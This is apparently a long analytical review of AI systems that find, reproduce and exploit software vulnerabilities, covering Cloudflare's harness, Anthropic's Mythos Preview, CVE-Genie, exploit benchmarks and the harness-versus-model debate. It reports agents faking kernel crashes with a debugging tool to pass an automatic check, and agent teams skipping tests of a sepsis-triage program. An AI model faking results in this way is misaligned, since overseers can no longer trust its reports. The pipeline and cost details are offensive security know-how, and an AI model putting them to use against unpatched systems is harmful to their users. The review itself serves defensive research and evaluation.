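By June 2026, Cloudflare's harness had produced 20,799 raw candidates, of which about 12,057 (58%) passed validation. Besides false findings, the other 8,700 or so included duplicates, findings that belonged elsewhere, and plausible findings that a person needed to reproduce. Cloudflare reports that its validator's rejection rate fell from 40% to 11% and credits the better background information that hunters now receive.

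The remaining findings were pooled with about 1,784 from another harness, for a total of 13,841. The second system removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were low-risk or filed against the wrong repository. This left 7,245 findings, or 52% of the pool, for engineers to act on.

Cloudflare puts the overall reduction at roughly 65%, which matches a drop from 20,799 candidates to 7,245. But some of the 7,245 may have come from the other harness. If all 1,784 of that harness's findings remained, only 5,461 of the original candidates did, a reduction of 74%. The true reduction is therefore between 65% and 74%.

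These numbers show how much the system discards, but not how often it is right to do so or how many of the 7,245 findings the engineers confirmed. In May 2026, when Cloudflare had found about 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that Cloudflare's team considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. That is encouraging, but the team was judging its own system.

The figures also exclude flaws that the system missed, either because no hunter reported them or because a later check wrongly rejected them. Suppose 50 of 100 candidates are real, and a validator wrongly rejects ten of the real ones and wrongly accepts five of the false ones. The validator accepts 45 candidates, of which 40 are real. Engineers see that 89% of the accepted candidates are real, but they don't see that the validator rejected ten real flaws.

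For the same reason, the fall in Cloudflare's rejection rate is hard to interpret. It could come from better hunters or a more lenient validator. Distinguishing the two would require running the validator on flaws already known to be real, such as those DARPA planted for its contest, or rechecking a sample of the rejected findings by hand.

### Human review at Anthropic

Carlini and colleagues compared the severity ratings that Anthropic's outside reviewers and the model gave in 198 reports. The ratings matched exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level of each other in 98%.

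Results from larger samples are less favorable. By May 2026, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical in severity. According to Anthropic, 90.6% of the findings were real, but the reviewers confirmed only 62.4% of all the findings as high or critical. They therefore rated about three in ten of the real flaws lower than the model had.

Maintainers disagree with the model more often. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of findings. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that high. Maintainers usually give a rating only when they publish an advisory, so these findings may not be typical. Still, maintainers know how people use their software,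 and a gap this wide suggests that Claude's ratings are a poor guide to what they should fix first.

The share of findings that prove real has stayed high. Anthropic's dashboard for 2 November 2026 shows that outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The reviewed findings were only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes the most severe, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

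Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts duplicates as confirmed findings, along with real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because an attacker can't normally reach the code. The share of reports that will require work from a maintainer is therefore probably lower than the confirmed share.

Garrity doubts the rate itself, partly because in September the record listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). These counts are weak evidence of false reports, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it replaces it with an edited one, and fixes take time to appear. Duplicates are a problem, though. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported findings after discovering that many were duplicates of its own earlier ones, so maintainers had received some bugs more than once.

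### Whether more agents check better

Human reviewers are scarce, but using more agents in their place can still leave false reports undetected. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including reviewers assigned to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a reported flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

If each of 80 agents had an independent 10% chance of noticing such a mistake, all of them would miss it only about once in 4,600 cases. The agents very probably made the same mistake for the same reason, so most of the 80 opinions added little. Using a different model for the second round of checks, as Cloudflare does, should make shared mistakes less likely, but different models can still have the same misconceptions.

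Agents in a team may also do less checking than an agent working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, where all the agents in a team used the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, but it was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between them.

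With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and five points or less for the remaining two. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, which made them less likely to notice that it was missing cases. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. Each coder had a module to finish, and none was specifically responsible for the safety of the whole program.

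Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically account for 84% of the gap in that task. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, they account for only 16% of a smaller gap, and even that could be due to chance.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap in either task, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The gap closed most reliably when the manager wrote a document of safety requirements and one coder, who was allowed to change any file, took responsibility for the safety of the finished program.

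These results undermine the assumption that adding reviewers makes a team more careful, but they don't show that validators in a vulnerability search neglect their work. None of this was security work, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Their agents also had to trade safety against cost, whereas a validator only has to try to disprove a claim. In Cloudflare's harness, ordinary code sends every finding to a validator, so checking never depends on an agent deciding that checking is its job. AXE's team of agents confirmed more flaws than a single agent did, but in both cases the final verdict came from fixed tests on the running program, not from another agent's opinion.

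## Reproducing known vulnerabilities and building exploits

A CVE entry identifies the software that administrators need to update, but it rarely includes a working test for the flaw. Building one used to take specialists a long time. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) cites a project in which 43 specialists spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or about ten hours per flaw. Agents can now reproduce many known flaws for a few dollars each. Since April 2026, the strongest models have also turned a fair number of known flaws into working exploits, which is harder and much more useful to an attacker.

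### The steps and who wants them

Reproduction starts with public information, such as the CVE entry, the vendor's advisory and the patch. A person or agent rebuilds the software as it was before the fix, along with any database or other service it needs, then writes a small test that triggers the flaw. They run the same test on the fixed version, where it should have no effect. In the shop example, the updated shop should refuse the £5 order.

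*A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) formally requires a valid test to trigger the flaw in the vulnerable version, leave observable evidence, and fail on the patched version. The last check isn't possible when no patched version is available.

Defenders use these tests to confirm that a fix works, find out which versions are vulnerable, and decide what to repair first. Researchers also need large collections of real flaws to measure how well security tools perform, but many existing collections are poor. Ullah and colleagues cite a finding that half the labels in one of them, Devign, are wrong. A reproduced flaw is a much more reliable benchmark item than code that someone has only labelled as vulnerable.

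The same test also helps an attacker start building an n-day exploit. Ullah and colleagues published their system's code and results, including the working exploits, but only for flaws with a public patch. They argue that this helps defenders more than attackers. But a patch protects only the people who have installed it, so the restriction does much less to reduce the risk to everyone else.

### CVE-Genie

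CVE-Genie sends each CVE through a fixed sequence of agents. Ordinary code first downloads the vulnerable source code, the patch and any advisories, and an agent condenses them into a summary. A second agent works out how to install the software, a third installs it, and a fourth writes the test that triggers the flaw. The last agent writes a verifier, a program that releases a secret string only if the test has the effect described in the CVE.

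Separate critic agents review the installation, the test and the verifier, and can send work back. Among other things, they check whether an agent has built a mock-up because the real software wouldn't install.

Ullah and colleagues ran CVE-Genie on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, with up to three attempts at each. The system used o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models whose training data ended before those CVEs came out. It reproduced 428 (51%), about half of which had no public proof of concept.

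CVE-Genie reproduced 73% of the flaws in libraries and frameworks, 45% of those in web applications, and 18% of those in desktop programs. In 198 of the 413 failures, the agents reached the limit of $5 or 45 minutes per attempt. They could use only a command line, so they could not reproduce many flaws that require clicking through a web page.

CVE-Genie's checks were strict. The researchers reviewed 50 of its successes by hand, and all were genuine. They also reviewed 50 of its failures and found that in 12 of them the agents had written a correct exploit, which the system rejected for lack of evidence. If that rate held for all the failures, CVE-Genie reproduced about 100 more flaws than it reported, which would raise its overall success rate to roughly 63%.

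Ullah and colleagues report an average cost of $2.77 per CVE but don't specify whether this covers all 841 CVEs or only the 428 that were reproduced. If it covers all of them, the experiment cost about $2,330, or $5.44 per reproduced CVE. If it covers only the successes, the failures add to the total. In earlier trials, a failed attempt cost up to $4 on average. Three attempts at that price for each of the 413 failures would bring the cost to about $14 per reproduced CVE, still far less than the cost of ten hours of a specialist's time.

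The researchers also tested whether the system needed so many agents. They chose 15 flaws that the full system reproduced reliably. A single agent with the same tools reproduced none of them, and the full system without its feedback loops reproduced five. This selection favours the full system, which had already reproduced each flaw several times. The conclusion that one agent can't do the job also soon became outdated. By February 2026, a single agent with a newer model was reproducing flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, although ordinary code, rather than the agent, installed the software.

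### Web services and the Linux kernel

Agents did much worse in an October 2025 study of web software, *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*. Liu, Zhao and colleagues, whose group also set out the three requirements for a valid test, tried 20 existing agent systems on three flaws and then tested the best three systems on 80. For the full task, each agent received only the source code and the CVE description. The best combination, the OpenHands agent system running Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 10% of the flaws on an average attempt and 22.5% at least once in three attempts.

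The same combination reproduced 63% of the flaws in JavaScript libraries, which need little more than a standard installation. A web service may need a database, a separate front end and several configuration files before it works, and the agents often failed to set these up. In these services, they reproduced 16% of the flaws that let an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, and none of those that let an attacker send commands to the database. However, they reproduced 60% of the flaws that let a malicious page act as a logged-in user.

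When the researchers told this combination exactly where each flaw was, 70% of its tests ran without errors, but only 21% triggered the flaw. Logins were a frequent obstacle, and performance fell by more than a third when the agents had incomplete login information. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers had barred all the agents from using a browser, which partly caused the login problems.

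CVE-Genie's much better result of 45% on web applications is weak evidence that it divided the work among its agents more effectively, because those agents could also read patches and advisories.

All three models in the web study (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) are now well behind the best. On CyberGym, the benchmark of 1,507 historical flaws, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.9% in June 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. Current models would probably do much better on the 80 web flaws too, though the improvement may be smaller than on CyberGym, which doesn't measure whether a model can get a complicated service to run.

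By February 2026, Liu and colleagues' later system, Cve2PoC, had reproduced 82.9% of 387 flaws in JavaScript packages and 54.3% of 230 flaws in software written in Go, JavaScript and Python. If a test fails because of a bug in the test itself, an agent fixes the bug, but if the approach is wrong, the planner starts again so that the system doesn't keep revising a test that could never work.

*Patch-to-PoC*, the Linux kernel study from the same month, gave an agent only the patch for each of 100 flaws that people had already exploited. The agent reproduced 56 in one run and 64 over repeated runs. The kernel had been a very hard target for such systems. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, only one team solved the kernel task in the semi-final, and the organisers left the kernel out of the final.

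The agent used GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, and spent an average of 19 minutes and $4.02 on each flaw. This average clearly includes the failures, so the average cost per flaw reproduced in the first run was $7.18. The agent had the most trouble with flaws that depend on the exact timing of simultaneous operations. It reproduced 29% of these, compared with 64% of the others.

The study's automatic check accepted any kernel crash, so the researchers read the records of that model's successes to confirm that each crash came from the right flaw. Across the study's two models, they found four cases in which an agent had used a debugging tool to fake a crash, and counted these as failures.

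Each Linux patch comes with a short message from its developer. When the message explained how to trigger the problem, the agent reproduced 6 of 8 flaws. When the message didn't acknowledge that anyone could trigger it, the agent still reproduced 6 of 13. These samples are small, but they support the advice of CISA and its partners against silent fixes, because an agent can often work out from the code alone what a patch repairs.

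OpenAI has since released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. No one has published a repeat of the kernel experiment with these models, but GPT-5.5 went further on a different set of 193 kernel flaws, building working exploits for 22 of them.

### Exploits for Firefox and Linux

Until early 2026, models were much better at reproducing flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, scored 74% on CyberGym but almost never produced a working exploit. Anthropic had it try to exploit flaws, all since fixed, that it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment, and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

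The 181 successes involve fewer than 181 different flaws, because the evaluation used 50 groups of crashes and the model must have exploited some of them repeatedly. The evaluation also ran the JavaScript engine without the real browser's sandbox, which limits the damage that malicious code can do. An attacker would need to escape from the sandbox as well. The comparison between the two models is still informative, because both had the same advantage.

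Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The model selected 40 as exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of them, or at least 21 of the original 100. For an attacker, the number of working exploits matters more than the success rate, since one may be enough. A model that can pick out the flaws worth trying also saves the attacker money.

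In a third experiment, Anthropic's models looked for flaws in about a thousand open-source projects and tried to exploit any they found as fully as possible. The company grades the results on five levels, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. In roughly 7,000 runs, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third level once and went no higher. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

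Carlini and colleagues report that company engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This anecdote doesn't show how often such requests succeed. In another case, the model found a memory flaw in software that separates customers' virtual machines in the cloud but couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

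### What the three benchmarks test

CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym all use real flaws with published fixes, but they cover different stages between a description of a flaw and an exploit. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests reproduction. *ExploitBench* (Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, 2026) and *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) test the stages after reproduction.

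| Benchmark | Known flaws | What the model receives | What it has to achieve | Mythos Preview's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507, in open-source programs | Description and vulnerable source code | A crash that the patched version doesn't share | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench | 41, in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Vulnerable version and patch | Up to 16 capabilities, ending with running any code | Full code execution on 21 flaws |
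| ExploitGym | 898, in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel | Source code, description and an input that already triggers the flaw | Running unauthorised code to obtain a secret string | 157 flaws |

ExploitGym gives the model an input that triggers the flaw, which is what the model has to produce on CyberGym. A high CyberGym score is therefore a poor predictor of a model's ExploitGym score. Opus 4.6 exploited only 15 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws, about a tenth as many as Mythos Preview, although their CyberGym scores differ by only nine percentage points.

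GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws on ExploitGym, the second-highest total. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, exploited 54, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited 12. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the kernel, exploiting 22 flaws to its 12, but worse on ordinary programs and Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each model worked as a coding agent in a standard harness, without a team of specialised agents. The developers had switched off safeguards, so the scores measure what the models can do, not what the public could get from them.

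GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task on average, including failures, or about $31,000 for the whole benchmark. That is roughly $260 per working exploit, compared with about $420 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 cost more to run, but each working exploit cost less because it succeeded more than twice as often.

The two-hour limit probably lowered some scores. Mythos Preview worked for an average of 102 minutes per task, so many of its attempts must have run close to the limit. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited only seven flaws, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, but it stopped after an average of 14 minutes, so its low score may reflect stopping early more than a lack of ability.

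ExploitGym counts a success only if the model used the intended flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview obtained the secret string in 226 tasks, but didn't use the intended flaw in 69 of them. Excluding those 69 makes sense when testing whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so 226 may be a better guide to the danger.

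ExploitBench shows in more detail where models get stuck. All the tested models could trigger the flaws. Only Opus 4.6 and later models made progress towards controlling memory inside the JavaScript engine's sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. No other model achieved full code execution on any flaw in the benchmark's standard harness, though another entry on the public scoreboard did so on two flaws using its developer's own harness.

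Full code execution on ExploitBench is roughly the same as controlling one browser tab. An attacker would still need to break out of the browser's outer sandbox to take over the computer.

### Memorised answers

All three benchmarks use flaws that were already public, so a model may have read about them during training. Carlini and colleagues give this as a reason for testing Mythos Preview mainly on unknown flaws. The concern is greatest for CyberGym, whose flaws were all public by its launch in June 2025, so newer models could have seen the flaws, the fixes and possibly the crashing inputs.

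The Linux reproduction study provides the best direct test of whether the model relies on memory, because it includes flaws from before and after the model's training data ended. GPT-5.1 Codex Max reproduced 34 of 58 flaws from before that date (59%) and 22 of 42 from after it (52%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from memory, but memory clearly doesn't explain most of the successes. CVE-Genie's 428 reproductions support this conclusion, since all the CVEs were published after its models' training data ended.

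To test exploit building, Cheng and colleagues had models attack 12 smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money. Reports of the real attacks on these contracts appeared in 2026, after the training data cutoffs of all the tested models. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview successfully attacked all 12 in simulation and took the equivalent of $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The ten fully patched programs that Mythos Preview took over are further evidence that it can build exploits that were not in its training data, because these programs had no published flaws left to exploit.

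Mythos Preview also built an exploit in ExploitBench that it can't simply have copied. The exploit worked almost every time, while the public exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Lee had privately discussed the same approach with the author of a public exploit, but they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about the technique. ExploitGym guards against copying by using an agent to review each successful attempt and reject those that merely reproduce a known public exploit.

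### Defences switched off

ExploitGym's main results come from tests without standard defences, such as randomising where a program keeps its data in memory. Real systems normally have these defences, so the 157 successes overstate how many of the flaws Mythos Preview could have exploited in practice. Wang, Schiller and colleagues found that turning the defences on reduced success substantially but didn't eliminate it.

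Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 51% of the flaws in ExploitBench, which keeps the standard defences on, but exploited only 21% of the ExploitGym flaws in the same JavaScript engine with defences off. These figures don't isolate the effect of the defences, because the two results differ in other ways. ExploitBench includes only flaws that experts know or strongly suspect to be exploitable, and it gives the model the patch, which shows exactly what was wrong. The 51% also combines six attempts at each flaw, half of them with prompts that encouraged the model to keep going.

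Many of the flaws in ExploitGym cannot be exploited. Its developers estimate a range for the share that can, and if the true figure is the middle of that range, about 65%, then Mythos Preview exploited 27% of the exploitable flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 21%. Neither ExploitGym nor ExploitBench gives a success rate that would apply to an arbitrary flaw in a well-defended system, but ExploitBench shows that the usual defences no longer reliably stop the strongest models.

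### Saturated benchmarks and Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the highest achievable score for the benchmark to distinguish between them. About 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so a perfect model would score around 95%. The real maximum may be lower, because the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. Anthropic reports that leading models can crash the program in more than 95% of the tasks if any flaw counts.

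Some observers saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, partly because several of the first comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Some comparisons also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index to get a broader measure. These include CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, as well as tests on whole simulated networks and capture-the-flag contests, in which a model must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. Epoch AI adjusted some scores for the highest result it considered achievable. It then fitted a trend to the index since early 2025 and compared each new model with that trend.

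Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier pace of progress, at which a model this capable would have appeared around November 2026 instead of April. The 90% interval runs from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The two intervals overlap slightly, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better at building exploits.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the smart contract tests and the simulated networks, so the size of the lead depends partly on which benchmarks existed in mid-2026. An index made only of the older, saturated tests would have shown a smaller lead because those tests had no room for a larger one. The share of ExploitGym's flaws that are exploitable is uncertain, but Epoch AI found that any assumption of 50% or more gives much the same result.

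The index mostly measures how well models build exploits, and only one of its benchmarks is explicitly about defence. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, and described it as only modestly better on such tests.

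## How much depends on the model and how much on the orchestration

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it considered the model far better than its predecessors at attacking software. Within weeks, several security specialists replied that much of this ability came from the harness. If they are right, restricting one model provides less protection than it seems to, because anyone can build a better harness around a model that is already on sale.

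*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, is the best-known reply. Fort wrote that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", meaning that the system would be harder for competitors to copy. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, by contrast, call Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits a "step-change" over earlier models.

The two sides agree on more than these phrases suggest. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos preview* (2026) reports that the older, publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 is "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities" and turned up serious ones almost everywhere the company looked, but is much less effective at building exploits. Fort accepts that none of the small models he tested came up with the most inventive step in Mythos Preview's exploit for FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. The dispute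 is therefore mostly about whether Mythos Preview finds flaws that cheaper models would miss or Anthropic simply searched harder.

### Three attempts to repeat Anthropic's findings

Anthropic described a handful of Mythos Preview's discoveries in detail once developers had patched them. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports an attempt to find five of these flaws again with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using the open-source coding agent opencode. Each model had three attempts at each flaw.

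| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan, a cryptography library | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 0 of 3 runs |
| FFmpeg | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL, another cryptography library | Partial | Partial |

"Partial" means the runs produced useful leads but not the flaw itself. In wolfSSL, the closest run flagged a missing check in the right place but was wrong about what an attacker could do as a result.

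Vidoc gave the models the file that contained the flaw. The model under test divided that file into sections (42 for FreeBSD), and a separate agent examined each section, with access to the rest of the code. A scan of one file cost less than $30.

The OpenBSD result suggests that the model matters, because both models had the same harness and the same file. But three runs are too few to rule out that GPT-5.4 can find the flaw, since a model that succeeds 60% of the time will still fail three times in a row in about one case in sixteen.

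In a narrower test, Fort gave eight cheap models only the faulty FreeBSD function and an explanation of where its data came from, and asked each to assess the function for vulnerabilities. The models couldn't run code or use other tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One small model explained it fully and another explained most of it, but a third classified the code as robust, although it had done well on FreeBSD. Fort concludes that ability in security work is "jagged", meaning that a model's success at one task is a poor predictor of its success at another.

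Niels Provos added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998. When he ran an early version of his IronCurtain harness on that code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spotted the flaw by reading but produced no test. Provos then worked directly with Opus 4.6, steering it by hand, until it could crash a running copy of OpenBSD.

His later investigations are more informative because they turned up flaws that nobody had reported. In the post that APNIC reprinted, Provos writes that IronCurtain with Opus 4.6 found a new vulnerability in a widely used media framework, though he had to help with the final reproduction. He then switched to GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and left the orchestration unchanged. The system found an 18-year-old memory flaw in another widely used library and built a test that confirmed it. Provos used a stronger model, Opus 4.7, to work out how serious the flaw was,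 and guided it himself.

GLM 5.1 cost roughly $30 per investigation, about as much as Sonnet and a fifth as much as Opus. It used 27 million tokens on average, compared with about 10 million for the Claude models, because it needed more rounds to reach the same point. The harness let a weaker model compensate with extra rounds, but a smaller model that Provos tried, a compressed version of Qwen 3.5, couldn't run the workflow at all.

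None of the three repeated Anthropic's full exploits. Vidoc didn't attempt them, Fort's models only discussed exploitation in text, and IronCurtain's workflow stops at a proof of concept. Commercial interests also affect this debate. Vidoc and AISLE sell security services that can run on other companies' models, so they benefit if customers believe the system matters most. Anthropic sells access to models and has the opposite interest.

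### How much the right piece of code gives away

Choosing where to look is a large part of finding a vulnerability, and Vidoc and Fort mostly made that choice for their models. At Vidoc's ceiling of $30 per file, scanning all of the FreeBSD kernel's roughly 35,000 files would cost about $1 million. Most files would cost far less, and a system can rank files first, as Anthropic's does, but the cost of scanning one known file doesn't include the cost of finding that file.

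*Ulysses* (2026) studied a system that builds exploits for web applications. The system succeeded against 4 of 25 applications without being told where the flaw was, and against 10 when it was given the location. The figures don't carry over directly to Vidoc's test because the task was to exploit flaws, not just spot them, but they suggest that a system's success can depend heavily on this kind of help.

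Knowing that a flaw exists also biases a test in less obvious ways. The experimenter can word the question to suit the flaw, and some of Fort's prompts hinted at the kind of arithmetic to consider. The experimenter also knows which answer is right, whereas in a real search it has to be picked out from many wrong ones. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in an autonomous search.

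A model that called everything vulnerable would have passed Fort's FreeBSD test. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a commenter compared the task to "distinguishing a needle from a single straw". Soon after publication, a reader tried the repaired function on one of the small models, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran the faulty and repaired versions through the models three times each. The six models with complete results flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18.

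False alarms matter far more in a whole codebase than in a test on one function. If one function in a thousand is faulty and a model wrongly flags two-thirds of the sound ones, it would report 666 false flaws along with the real one. The rate for ordinary functions should be lower than for repaired code, which is unusually hard to judge because it closely resembles faulty code. But even a 5% rate would produce about 50 false reports for each real flaw.

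Fort answered the objection about pre-selected code with a second experiment, described in *System Over Model*. The experiment used a deliberately simple scanner that examines every file in a project. For each file, a cheap model writes a short security briefing, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings sceptically over several rounds. The scanner has no agents that choose their next step, and it never runs the code.

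Both experiments used three of the same small models, so their results give a rough idea of the scanner's effect. When Fort gave them the faulty FreeBSD function, they found the flaw in nine of nine runs and wrongly flagged the repaired version in four of nine. When the scanner gave them the whole 1,653-line file, they found the flaw in six of nine runs and wrongly flagged the repaired version in one of nine. They missed the flaw more often because the task was harder, but the rounds of review probably account for much of the drop in false alarms.

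Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. The scan took ten hours and produced hundreds of reports. Fort's team used coding assistants and manual review to check the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated highest. Several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and began preparing a fix, and FreeBSD's security team started investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. Model use for the whole project, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

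This is much better evidence than the test on a single function, because it shows that a very cheap model can find new bugs in heavily reviewed code without anyone telling it where to look. But it doesn't show that the model can match Mythos Preview. When Fort published, the severity of the most promising finding was still undecided. The $100 also excludes the work of checking reports, and a real flaw could easily rank too low among hundreds of reports for anyone to check. Fort also tested the scanner on flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL. It reliably detected only a handful, and he expects it to miss many of the more complex logic errors.

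*System Over Model, Tested* describes an outside test of Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both models initially seemed to miss the flaw that Mythos Preview had found, but a repeat run cast doubt on that conclusion. Because the models' results varied between runs, a single run is a poor test of what the scanner can do.

AISLE also points out that it and Anthropic each received credit for three CVEs in the same FreeBSD release cycle. The comparison doesn't include their budgets, though, and the equal count would be impressive if they had spent the same amount on the search.

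### One model in different harnesses

Testing the same model with different harnesses gives a cleaner measure of what the harness contributes. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery*, an April 2026 paper on designing harnesses automatically, reports that changing the harness alone can multiply a model's success rate several times on public tests of agents. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites research in which results varied more between harnesses than between models, and changing the harness even reversed the models' ranking. These findings concern agents in general, but vulnerability discovery may depend on different abilities.

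*MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested vulnerability detection specifically. One agent repeatedly rewrites the harness that another agent uses, guided by how well each version performs. The detecting agent sees one function at a time, and each faulty function is paired with a repaired version. A pair counts as correct only if the agent flags the faulty version and clears the repaired one, so flagging everything scores zero and tossing a coin for each function scores about 25%.

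The researchers developed harnesses with four models and tested the harnesses on 430 new pairs. The best improvements ranged from 5.6 percentage points for GLM-5.3 to 25.8 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, with Opus 4.6 gaining 8.4. The harness developed with Opus 4.6 also raised the score of a newer model, Opus 5, by 14.7 points. A harness can therefore help models it wasn't designed for, which matters when a company releases a new model and many harnesses already exist.

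Ceka and colleagues report that DeepSeek's score rose to 2.9 times its starting level and Opus 5's to 1.7 times. These multiples imply that DeepSeek went from about 14% to 39%, and Opus 5 from about 21% to 36%. On this task, DeepSeek with a well-adapted harness outscored Opus 5 with the original one, although Opus 5 scored higher when both used the original harness.

The improved harnesses mainly made the models less likely to report flaws. They cut false alarms on the development set by 33% to 60%, but the models generally missed more real flaws as well. That trade is worthwhile if people have to check every report, but less so for someone who can test thousands of reports automatically and needs only one to be real.

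More agents didn't necessarily make a better harness. With GPT-4o, Ceka and colleagues' single agent got 103 of 435 pairs right, while three systems that coordinate several agents got 81, 44 and 22. The 103 overstates the single agent's advantage because it comes from the best of several harnesses the researchers tried on GPT-4o. The worst of them scored about the same as the best multi-agent system. Even 103 is slightly below the 109 expected from coin tosses, so the comparison mostly shows how hard it is to judge a function without seeing the surrounding code or running a test.

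A harness may also supply much of what is needed to find the flaws. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) searching one application for nine planted flaws. The full system found all nine. Without the handmade starting material, the pattern-matching code and the step that tidied up its answers, the same model produced no finding that a crash confirmed. Most of the skill in this case came from the people who built the harness, and the system might do much worse on software they hadn't prepared it for.

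### Different models in one harness

Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same harness it used for Mythos Preview. These models found "a fair number" of the same bugs, and some reasoned about them better than the engineers had expected. Typically, though, a model would identify an interesting bug, explain why it mattered and then stop. Mythos Preview went on to combine several minor bugs into one serious, working exploit. Cloudflare considered this the main change from earlier models.

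The comparison supports the view that both the model and the harness matter. If other models found many of the same bugs, a good harness can give them much of Mythos Preview's ability to find bugs, but if they consistently failed to combine those bugs, the harness didn't supply that skill. Cloudflare doesn't name the other models or give any counts. It had also used Mythos Preview to adapt the harness to that model's strengths, which may have put the others at a disadvantage. A harness designed to make a weaker model continue after its first finding might have narrowed the gap.

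The evidence from exploit tests is stronger. On ExploitBench, one competing entry achieved full code execution on two flaws with a developer's own harness, compared with 21 for Mythos Preview in the standard harness. Nobody has shown that a harness can close this gap, although few people seem to have tried on the same flaws with a comparable budget.

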